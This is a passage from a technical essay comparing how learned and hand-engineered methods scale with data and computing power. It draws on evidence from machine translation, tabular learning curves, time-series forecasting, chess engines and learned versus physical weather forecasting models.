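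Sennrich and Zhang kept the settings they had chosen for 100,000 words at all the larger sizes, which put the neural system at a disadvantage. On the full text, it scored 32.80, while an earlier variant scored 33.60. The settings also worked on a Korean-English collection of about 2.3 million words, where the tuned neural system scored 10.37, the phrase-based system 6.57 and the neural baseline 2.93.

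This is good evidence for the view that ideas matter more than compute. The crossing moved because people had learned how to train networks on small datasets, and they didn't need more text or cheaper computation to do it.

### Rankings that depend on the text

Koehn and Knowles also trained German-English systems on five kinds of text and tested each system on the kind it had trained on.

| Kind of text | Training data (words) | Phrase-based | Neural |
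|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0 million | 39.8 | 42.1 |
| Koran | 9.8 million | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Medical | 14.3 million | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Law | 18.1 million | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Film subtitles | 114.4 million | 22.1 | 25.9 |

The neural system won on the smallest and largest collections and lost on the three in between. No single word count separates its wins from its losses, so the figure of 15 million words applies only to one language pair and one kind of text.

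When Koehn and Knowles trained both systems on all five collections together, the phrase-based system overtook the neural one on software text, the opposite of what the crossing model predicts. The phrase-based system improved from 39.8 to 44.7, while the neural system fell from 42.1 to 35.3. The training data had grown about 50-fold, but most of it was film subtitles. On medical text, the same change put the neural system ahead, 45.1 to 42.2. More data improves performance as a learning curve describes only if the new examples resemble the ones the system will process in use.

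Which system ranks higher depends on the test text as well as the training data. The neural system trained on subtitles did better than the phrase-based system on subtitles, but on medical text it scored 9.3 against 17.8. Even when trained on all 385.7 million words, the English-Spanish neural system did worse than the phrase-based one on sentences of 60 word pieces or more, and its translations of the longest sentences were too short. A neural system can therefore be ahead on average over ordinary news sentences but still behind for a particular use.

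### How often curves cross

One pair of translation systems can't show how common reversals are. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, had already warned that researchers were comparing language methods only on small training sets. For most core tasks, researchers used a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. Banko and Brill compared several learning methods on far more labelled data, using the task of choosing the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". This task needs no hand labelling, because correctly written text already contains the right answer. Their warning also applies to translation, where a comparison limited to a million words would have put the phrase-based system of Koehn and Knowles far ahead.

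Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) compared the learning curves of logistic regression and decision trees in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, one of the largest early studies of its kind. A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to its features. Trees are more flexible because the result of one test can change which test comes next, whereas logistic regression only adds up weighted features. Logistic regression tended to do better on small training sets and trees on large ones, often even when the data came from the same source. Viering and Loog count crossings in 15 of the 36 datasets and call this perhaps the most convincing evidence that learning curves cross.

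In the other 21 datasets, the curves did not visibly cross, though some might have with more data. Perlich and colleagues also found that trees were often better on large samples where the lowest error any classifier could reach was small. A plausible reason is that noise makes it harder for a flexible method to distinguish real patterns from chance ones, so the curves for a noisy dataset would cross only with more data than it contains.

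Viering and Loog count seven crossings between the learning curves of naive Bayes and logistic regression in Ng and Jordan's 15 datasets. Xue and Titterington repeated those experiments and doubted that the reversal was reliable. These counts support the claim that reversals are common, but they can't give a reliable rate, particularly since nobody chose the datasets as a representative sample of real problems.

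Strang and colleagues compared linear and non-linear methods on 294 datasets. According to Viering and Loog, the comparison gave evidence that non-linear methods do better on large datasets and that the number of features also matters. This is weaker evidence for a crossing than a curve measured on growing samples of one dataset would be, because large datasets may differ from small ones in more than size.

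Two papers suggest that learning curves do not cross. One of them, Kohavi (1996), compared naive Bayes with decision trees. Perlich and colleagues replied that its datasets may have been too small for the curves to cross. Their reply is reasonable but hard to refute, because the same could be said of any two curves that have not yet crossed.

The other paper, by Bornschein and colleagues (2020), compared neural network designs on standard image datasets. Its result agrees with the near-parallel curves that Hestness and colleagues measured for different networks. Viering and Loog allow that deep learning may be an exception for reasons researchers don't yet understand. The result also fits the theory, in which a method falls behind because its assumptions impose a higher error floor. Two networks flexible enough to represent the right answer need not have different floors. But this can't hold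 for all networks, since the Vision Transformer overtook convolutional networks on very large image collections.

### Early leads on very small samples

The LCDB 1.1 database provides broader evidence about crossings on tabular data. For each pair of methods, Yan and colleagues calculated how often, across 72 datasets, the first method led with 16 training examples, and how often it led at that size but trailed with the largest training set. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the first method loses an early lead.

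The chance of a reversal varies a lot between pairs of methods. Yan and colleagues picked five methods whose curves rarely cross and five whose curves often do, and in each group tried dropping the methods that performed worst on small samples. In the group with frequent crossings, this procedure missed both the best and the second-best method in about 80 per cent of cases when it started with 16 examples. Choosing one of the five at random would miss both in only 60 per cent of cases, so selecting these methods by their early performance was worse than choosing by chance. However, Yan and colleagues had chosen this group because its curves often cross.

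The procedure did much better when it started with 59 examples. Many of the crossings must therefore happen on very small samples, where a few unusual examples can decide the ranking. These crossings are weak evidence of whether a flexible method will overtake a structured one after a million examples.

Yan and colleagues compare only the two ends of each pair of curves, so their count of crossings misses a method that falls behind and then recovers. Every method also ran with its default settings at every training-set size, and those defaults caused some of the odd shapes in the database. The small neural networks learn in batches, and at certain training-set sizes the last batch held only one or a few examples, which made the error jump. Rescaling the input features removed these jumps, and also the sudden drops in error that had looked like thresholds, so a crossing that disappears after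 rescaling reflects the software more than the two methods.

### Forecasting with short and long series

In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues reported that traditional statistical methods beat machine learning at forecasting time series, such as monthly sales, from their own past values. Most of the machine-learning methods even lost to a rule that repeats the last known value from the same season. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares suspected that the 1,045 monthly series in the earlier study were too short, at 66 to 144 observations each.

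Cerqueira and colleagues collected 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained five statistical and five machine-learning methods on the first 18 observations and used them to predict the 19th. Then they added the 19th to the training data, predicted the 20th, and so on to the end of the series. At each step they ranked the ten methods on every series by the size of their errors and averaged the ranks. The statistical methods ranked better at first, but the machine-learning methods overtook them as the training data grew. They conclude that the earlier finding that statistical methods predict better holds only for "an extremely low sample size".

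Ranks show which method wins more often but not by how much, so we can't work out slopes or floors from them. The tuning was fairer than in the first translation study. The statistical software chose settings automatically for three of its methods, and Cerqueira and colleagues tuned the machine-learning methods on validation data.

Many forecasters may still have too little data to see the reversal. A thousand monthly observations cover 83 years, while the longest series in the earlier study covered 12. A company with ten years of monthly sales has only 120 observations, and it can't reach the other end of that curve by buying more computation. It could train one model on the sales of many products together, but Cerqueira and colleagues tested only methods that use one series at a time.

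### Which of these comparisons involve engineered methods

Almost all of these studies compare learned methods with each other. Phrase-based and neural translation, logistic regression and decision trees, and naive Bayes and logistic regression differ in how much structure they have, but all of them get most of their information about the task from data. The crossings between their performance curves support the general principle that structure helps most when data are scarce, but they don't show that a learned method will overtake a system whose content experts wrote by hand.

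The forecasting study comes closer. The rule that repeats last season's value involves no learning. Exponential smoothing, another of the statistical methods, predicts a weighted average of past values, with less weight on older ones, and fits only a few numbers to the data. People chose the form of both methods. But Cerqueira and colleagues rightly call their division between statistics and machine learning "a bit artificial". One of their five machine-learning methods is a generalized linear model, the type of model that served as the engineered method in Richman's insurance comparison. They also used classical statistical techniques to remove seasonal patterns and trends from the data before applying the machine-learning methods, so the winning methods relied partly on engineered knowledge.

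Richman's comparison is still the clearest case of an engineered method losing its lead as training data grows, although there are doubts about exactly where the curves cross.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would draw samples from one large dataset, in sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. At every size, the researchers would retune both methods, with the same budget for each. Viering and Loog recommend retuning for each training set because the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, treat the search for settings as part of the method, so all the data used in the search must come out of the training sample. Under that rule, the extra 7,584 sentences in the translation experiment would count as training data for both systems.

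Equal tuning is harder to define for an engineered method. Instead of searching for better settings, an expert looks at the data, notices what the rules get wrong and revises them. A fair comparison would give experts time to do this at each sample size, using only the examples in that sample. If researchers retune the network at each size but leave the rules fixed, the result shows only that a network can beat unrevised rules. There is no obvious way to convert hours of expert work into hours of computation, but researchers could at least report both.

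The experiment would also have to separate real crossings from noise. If a method gets 20 per cent of 200 test examples wrong, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so two curves that run close together can appear to cross several times by chance. Small test sets like this are common. Eve and colleagues report that more than half of the most popular datasets on OpenML, a public collection for machine-learning research, have fewer than 1,000 examples. They recommend splitting the data into training and test sets many times and averaging the results. In their experiments on real data, 20 such splits reduced the noise as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have. At best, that would cut the standard error in the example to about 0.9 points.

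Doing all this for many methods would take a lot of processor time. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, observe that existing comparisons of learning curves report experimental results without answering general questions about the curves. A general answer would need many datasets, and LCDB 1.1 took about 600,000 hours of processor time with only one group of settings per method. Trying 20 groups at every training-set size would take about 12 million hours. Comparing one expert-built system with one learned system on a single large dataset would take far less time and be more relevant to the dispute over engineered methods than finding another thousand crossings between learned ones.

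## Whether engineered systems also improve with more hardware

An engineered system that gains nothing from more training data may still improve on a faster computer, and Sutton's argument is mainly about computing power. He claims that systems built on human knowledge plateau. The crossing model doesn't require a plateau, because a learned method can overtake an engineered one that keeps improving, as long as the engineered one gains less from added computing power.

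Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list from 1984 to 2018, when people wrote the evaluation functions of nearly all the leading programs. Ratings rose steadily with no apparent plateau, apart from a jump in 2008 worth four years of earlier progress. Both the programs and the computers changed over those years, so we can't tell from the list how much the hardware contributed.

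### Chess programs from 1957 to 2019

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares performance with computing power in chess, Go, protein folding, oil exploration and weather forecasting. For chess, it measures computing power in positions examined per second. Across 31 programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and computing power explained 88 per cent of the variance in ratings. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, to plan the hardware they would need to beat Kasparov.

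A player rated D Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent and a lead of 242 gives 80 per cent. The odds, meaning the ratio of the player's expected score to the opponent's, grow tenfold with every 400 points. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, the odds when playing a fixed opponent therefore grow as computing power to the power 0.6 (242/400). A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of computing power thus means that the odds follow a power law, with no plateau.

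Positions per second is an imperfect measure of hardware because faster code raises it on the same machine, so some software improvements count as computing power. The sources for the chess data also include pages about AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which are learned programs, so the sample may not consist only of engineered ones.

### Go, proteins and oil

The figure for Go is almost the same, at 246 Elo points, but we can learn little from it about engineered systems, because the 104 observations include both hand-built programs from the 1990s and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program based on neural networks. In 2006, between the two, programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges positions by playing out many possible continuations. A line fitted to all these programs therefore measures the effect of new methods as well as faster computers. Computing power explains only 49 per cent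 of the variance.

For protein folding, the task of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, Thompson and colleagues searched about 200 publications and found usable computing figures for only five models. Two of the five are AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which are learned systems. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale, but that gain includes the change from older methods to AlphaFold.

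The paper also reports a cleaner test by Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers. Rosetta generates many candidate shapes for a protein and ranks them with an energy formula that its designers chose, so it is closer to an engineered method than AlphaFold is. The project generated more candidates for each protein and left the rest of the method unchanged. According to the paper's text, a tenfold increase in computation improved performance on the hardest proteins by 3 per cent, but the gain calculated from its table is only 0.3 of a point out of 100. Even a gain of three points would be less than half of what the five-model comparison suggests.

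Oil exploration is a better example of an engineered method. Seismic modelling uses equations for how waves travel through rock to work out what lies underground. These equations were already known in the late 1970s, but computers were too slow to solve them in full for the more complex models, so companies pieced together two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modelling had become possible by 1982. Thompson and colleagues cite a success rate of 70 per cent for wells drilled with it, against 30 to 35 per cent without it.

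For BP's exploratory offshore wells, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a success rate 43 percentage points higher, after an adjustment for wells getting harder to find each year. That adjustment is fragile because BP's computing power grew so steadily that the year alone explains 94 per cent of the variation in its logarithm, which makes the effects of computing power and time hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but dropped all but BP because the data were too few or too unreliable.

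### Two trends that rose together

The same problem affects chess. Ratings rose by about 37.6 Elo points a year, and computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Dividing one trend by the other gives 269 points per tenfold increase, close to the regression's estimate of 242. If ten times the computing power were really worth only 150 points, and better software added the other 119 over the same seven years, the regression would still attribute nearly all of the improvement to computing power, and the fit would be just as close.

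One standard remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, testing whether unusually large increases in computing power go with unusually large increases in ratings. When Thompson and colleagues did this, the estimate for chess fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 55. That is compatible with no effect and, barely, with the 200 points that Deep Blue's designers assumed. Computing power explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the changes. The estimate for Go held up much better, at 209. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is demanding because it measures only immediate gains from new hardware, whereas programmers may need years to make full use of it.

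They defend a causal reading mainly on the grounds that researchers in all five fields have shown by experiment that more computation improves results. They note one possible exception, chess after 1997, when engines ran on cheaper computers and their owners may have taken less care to prove that extra computation helped. They add that system owners in these fields spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, which would make little sense if the computers didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that more computing power improves performance, but neither shows that the effect is as large as the regressions suggest.

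### Old and new engines on old and new computers

Chess programs, also called engines, allow a direct experiment, because old software still exists and researchers can limit how much computation it gets. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of this experiment. He wanted to distinguish progress due to better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. *Computer Chess and Search* gives an example of software being adapted to a bigger computer. Cray Blitz examined only selected moves until its author had a faster computer, and then switched to examining all of them.

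Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter measures how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much computation the old engine needs to keep up. Suppose the new engine needs a hundredth of the old hardware in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern hardware in the second. Then the software has improved a hundredfold at the task the old engine was built for, and the remaining factor of a hundred comes from adapting to bigger computers.

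Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run something like the first match. He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine that still had a handwritten evaluation function, and estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, matched the engine's speed to old processors more carefully and moved the date to 1997. The engines actually available for ordinary computers didn't reach that level until about 2006.

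For the later estimate, he had Stockfish 8 play against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, and kept halving the time for twelve steps. The result is a compute-performance curve for an engineered system whose code never changes. The table shows every fourth step, so each row has about 16 times the computation of the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Gain per tenfold increase since the row above |
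|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | – |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 747 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 335 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 81 |

The engine improved at every step, but each further gain took far more computation, so any single figure for its slope, such as 242 points, is only an average. The last doubling added only 14 points. The matches at the high-computation end had only 100 games each, which gives each step a standard error of up to 35 points, but the flattening across the whole table is much too large to be chance.

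The curve flattens earlier for some engines than for others. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a program from 2013, a doubling still added 70 points up to about 4 million positions examined per move. For Stockfish 8, the limit was about 1 million.

Chess itself may cause part of the flattening. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) had the commercial program Fritz 6 play itself, with one copy searching one ply (one player's move) deeper than the other. The experiment consisted of 17,150 games at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As both copies searched deeper, the one with the extra ply won less often and drew more often, but lost about as often. If neither side makes a decisive mistake, more search can't turn the draw into a win. A learned engine would face the same limit, so diminishing returns alone do not show that an engineered method has a lower ceiling.

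In the fast games of 2020, the neural network was some 90 points stronger than Stockfish's handwritten evaluation in the same search, so the handwritten evaluation had not reached such a limit. On Hippke's curve, the last 97 points took 16 times the computation. If the handwritten version of 2020 had a similar curve, it would have needed roughly 16 times the hardware to match the network.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first tested Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against Stockfish 14. Stockfish 14 won all 1,000 games, so he could not estimate the difference in strength. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home computers became about eight times as fast between those years. With eight times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, or about 209 per tenfold increase. It needed 32 times the computation to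 match Stockfish 13.

Hippke concludes that hardware explains 30 to 50 per cent of the improvement over those eight years, depending on whether the total was 631 points, as in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions, or 379, as on a list that also includes other engines. All his games lasted 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 13 has a neural network and Stockfish 3 does not, so the factor of 32 includes the change from an engineered evaluation to a learned one as well as ordinary software improvements.

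These experiments use different pairs of engines, so we can't compare their results to find out how much of the progress came from adapting engines to bigger computers. They do show that handwritten engines gain a lot from hardware, and why the 88 per cent from the regression is not the share of progress that hardware caused.

In Hippke's earlier experiment, the one learned engine, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of about 3,000. He later commented that neural networks scaled slightly better than traditional engines with more computation and worse with less. This matches the pattern Chung drew, but Hippke warns that the comparison is difficult because older computers lack the memory and graphics processors that neural networks rely on.

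### Chess knowledge and search depth

*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) starts from two extremes. An engine that could search to the end of every game would need no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, and one that could judge every position perfectly would need no search. Handwritten knowledge must therefore eventually lose its value as computers get faster, but this may happen only at search depths that no real program reaches.

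Berliner and colleagues tested this in 1990 by varying knowledge and search depth independently. They compared the chess machine Hitech with Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge. Each played at six fixed depths, from 4 to 9 plies, and each of the 12 versions played every other in 16 games. According to Heinz, each extra ply added an average of 195 rating points for Hitech and 232 for Lotech. Taken at face value, these averages mean that Lotech narrowed the gap by 37 points per ply, or 185 points over the whole range.

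That would mean knowledge loses value as search deepens, but the evidence is weak. The score in a 16-game match between equal players has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. Heinz reanalysed this and other self-play experiments and found that none had enough games to measure differences in strength reliably. He estimates that each match needs at least 1,000 games, about as many as Berliner and colleagues played in their whole experiment.

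Other researchers had found that extra search depth continued to help. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that in chess, a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scored about 80 per cent, with no obvious decline at greater depths. In Othello and checkers, each additional ply helped less than the one before. Junghanns and Schaeffer argue that the chess results are misleading and reflect peculiarities of chess and of chess programs. Heinz didn't find their evidence convincing, but his own larger experiment with Fritz 6 also showed diminishing returns.

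The Stockfish tests of 2020 also varied the quality of the engine's evaluation and the amount of computation separately. The neural network's better evaluation was worth nearly as much with 16 times the computation, even though the engines searched far more positions than Hitech could. Knowledge may become less useful as search deepens if the engine can discover the same facts by looking a few moves ahead, but remain useful if the consequences lie beyond the reach of any practical search.

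### Methods that can't use a faster computer

A handwritten evaluation function gives a chess position the same score on any computer. Faster hardware improves play only by letting the search apply the function to more positions. Marsland and Björnsson note that faster search dramatically improved even the simplest programs, which had only elementary chess knowledge.

Programs outside games can also benefit from faster hardware. SAT solvers, for example, search for a way to make a logical formula true. Gwern summarizes a study by Fichte and colleagues (2020) that compared old and new solvers on old and new computers. It found that performance had improved about 2.5 times since 2000, with software contributing slightly more than hardware. Simulations, such as seismic models and weather forecasts, can use the extra speed for a finer grid or more runs.

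A rule base, which is a collection of if-then rules written by experts, cannot use more computing power to improve its answers. Once the program has applied every rule that fits a case, it has its answer, and a faster computer only produces that answer sooner. The same is true of a fixed formula, and of the insurers' GLM once its coefficients have been fitted. Sutton's plateau claim fits these methods well. If nobody revises them, their compute-performance curves are flat from the point where there is enough compute to run the program.

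Not every learned method can use extra computation either. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who recalls that around 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as powerful. At the time, progress seemed to depend on better algorithms. With the language model GPT-3, he later saw a system improve at many tasks simply because someone trained a larger version.

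Search programs don't always improve steadily with more hardware. A commenter on Christiano's question says, without citing a test, that old Go engines running on large clusters can't match KataGo, a modern learned engine, even when KataGo considers only one line of play per move. If that is right, the old engines could use more computation but gained too little from it, probably because they evaluated positions poorly. The plateau claim would then apply to some search programs as well as to rule bases, depending on the game.

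Faster computers also help the people who write the rules. Stockfish's developers test changes to the code by playing thousands of quick games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of the 1990s. The resulting improvements shift the engine's curve instead of moving the engine along it, so an experiment that keeps the code fixed won't measure them. A rule base can benefit in the same way if its designers can automatically test whether a new rule helps.

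To test whether another engineered system improves with more hardware, researchers could keep its code fixed and run it with computing budgets from, say, one to 10,000 units, adjusting only settings such as search depth or grid size. They could then run a learned system on the same tasks with the same budgets. If both stop improving at the same level, the task probably sets the limit. If only the engineered system stops, its designers have left out something that more computation can't supply. Adding a search procedure to the same rules and repeating the test would show whether the system was limited by its rules or by lacking a way to use more computation.

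## Weather forecasting, where both curves were measured

For decades, weather agencies have recorded how accurate their forecasts were and how much computing power they used. Since 2023, learned models have competed with those forecasts on the same tests.

Numerical weather prediction, the engineered method, starts with data assimilation, which combines millions of scattered observations with a physical model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere on a grid. A program then solves the equations for the air's momentum, mass and heat in every grid box, one short time step after another. It uses approximate formulas, tuned by scientists, for clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, describe a last step that removes systematic errors statistically, so the engineered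 method also has a learned part.

Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions splits each box into eight, so it takes about eight times the computation. A finer grid usually needs shorter time steps too, which adds more computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) narrowed its boxes from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. If the vertical spacing had shrunk by the same factor, the eightfold rule would imply nearly 13,000 times the computation. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that boxes 1 km wide, with 200 vertical levels, would take another 2,000 times as much.

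### US temperature forecasts since 1972

Thompson and colleagues' study of computing power in chess and Go also covered weather forecasting, using records from NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasts. The average error in NOAA's forecasts of daily high and low temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F (3.2°C) in 1972 to 3.0°F (1.7°C) in 2017. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

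They report that NOAA's computing power grew by 48.2 per cent a year, or tenfold about every six years. At that rate, nearly halving the error took roughly 50 million times the computing power. If the error follows a power law with no floor, the slope is about 0.04. (They also report almost a trillion-fold growth in computing power between 1956 and 2017, but 48.2 per cent a year compounds to only about 26 billion-fold over that period.)

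That slope is very shallow, but the curve shows no plateau. In the straight line that Thompson and colleagues fitted, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a third of a degree, whether the error is 5.8°F or 3.0°F. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero.

As in chess, the line also mixes the effect of computing power with the effects of everything that improved alongside it. Schultz and colleagues attribute the progress to satellites, better data assimilation and better formulas for small-scale processes, as well as finer grids. Thompson and colleagues say that NOAA tests the effect of computing power directly by giving a forecast more computing time, but they report no figures from those tests.

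### From single stations to the whole globe

In the 1990s, researchers trained small neural networks to forecast the weather at individual stations. According to Schultz and colleagues, by 2020 the few attempts to replace the whole numerical forecasting process either predicted no more than about a day ahead or used only a small part of the available data. In *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?*, Durran (2021) presented a global model that forecast six variables with a convolutional network. Its grid points were about 1.4 degrees apart, or 155 km at the equator.

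Two years later, Huawei published Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind published GraphCast. Both use grid points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km. Pangu-Weather is a transformer, and GraphCast is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points on a mesh. Each takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step.

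*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, using forecasts for 2020 over all land except Antarctica. GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is), but Pangu-Weather did not. All three predicted wind speed more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times.

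Which model is most accurate depends on the lead time. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, checked 2022 forecasts from Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and HRES against the same data. One day ahead, HRES was slightly more accurate than every learned model for both temperature and wind. At longer lead times, Aurora was the most accurate for temperature, followed by GraphCast.

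ECMWF now runs its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physical one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). AIFS went into operation on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, followed on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned forecasts beat the physical ones for most variables, with errors typically 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range (up to about 15 days). For rain and snow, the improvement gives between half a day and a day of extra warning. The learned model is also much better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, but it tends to underestimate their strength.

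In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both the AIFS and the IFS. It reports that the new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, with wave-height errors about 10 per cent lower than those of the new IFS. The IFS, the physical system, still has a much finer grid, at 9 km against 31 km. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physical system indispensable for high-resolution forecasts and for modelling how the atmosphere interacts with the rest of the Earth system.

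The physical system was also still improving when the learned one overtook it. An upgrade in November 2024 improved ECMWF's medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent. Haiden and Chevallier call it the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air forecasts from a single upgrade since 2011. Sutton's claim that engineered methods plateau therefore doesn't describe this case.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

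For record-breaking weather, however, Zhang and colleagues found that HRES had smaller errors than all the learned models at almost every lead time. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in the 1979 to 2017 data for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with conditions outside their training data.

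Another possible explanation is that these learned models train by minimizing squared or absolute error, which rewards a forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose the existing record is 40°C, and there is a 30 per cent chance of 42°C and a 70 per cent chance of 36°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37.8°C, which gives no sign of a possible record. A physical model run once gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes show 42°C. If researchers examine only the days when a record fell, they face what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, because they penalize the learned model for averaging and ignore the physical model's false alarms.

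Biegert and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake. The table shows their results for heat records in 2022, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
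| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did best on a score computed only on record-breaking days. The learned models did better at longer lead times on a score that also counted false alarms, but that score penalized a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Neither score weighs the two errors equally, and an emergency service that would rather prepare unnecessarily than miss a heatwave could reasonably choose HRES.

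Biegert and colleagues found that all the models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather's somewhat less so, and that the models differed mainly in how often they forecast an extreme. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically recalibrated each model's forecasts before comparing them, and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection and repeated their test on cases where the forecast, instead of the observation, exceeded the record. HRES still performed best.

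Comparing ensembles is fairer because both methods then give probabilities. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24 per cent lower than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent lower. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the overall result.

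Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physical ensemble, as many forecasting centres do before issuing a forecast. The correction alone reduced the Brier score for record heat by 14 per cent, more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement. Much of the learned models' lead therefore comes from errors that a small learned addition to the physical model can remove, much as in the hybrid that Garcia Satorras and colleagues tested.

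Wind is a harder case for the learned models. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with a physical one at lead times of two to ten days. The learned ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, and for heat their advantage grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin or the lead time grew.

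The choice of reference data can also change the ranking. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, some rankings reversed when they changed only the dataset they treated as the truth. In the two ensemble comparisons, Wessel and colleagues found that the physical ensemble forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones. They used different reference data and grids, which may explain the disagreement. Both ensemble comparisons cover only 2022, so they can't show how the models would handle kinds of extreme weather that didn't occur that year. But they are strong evidence against the claim that learned models in general fail beyond historical heat records.

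### Physics in the training data

Much of these learned models' success depends on the method they outperform. They learn mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physical model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most such models also need the physical system's analysis of current conditions to make a forecast. These models replace the step that solves the physical equations, but they still rely on data assimilation to produce that analysis.

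A learned model can beat the physical model used to produce its training data. Observations repeatedly correct the reanalysis, so a network trained on it can learn how the atmosphere developed when the physical model alone would have drifted from the real weather.

Changes to the physical system therefore affect the learned one. ECMWF first trains the current AIFS ensemble for 300,000 steps on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. According to ECMWF, it then trains the ensemble for another 7,900 steps on more recent analyses from the physical system, including some from the version introduced in May 2026. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports some loss of skill even after this additional training, with the largest losses in the Arctic.

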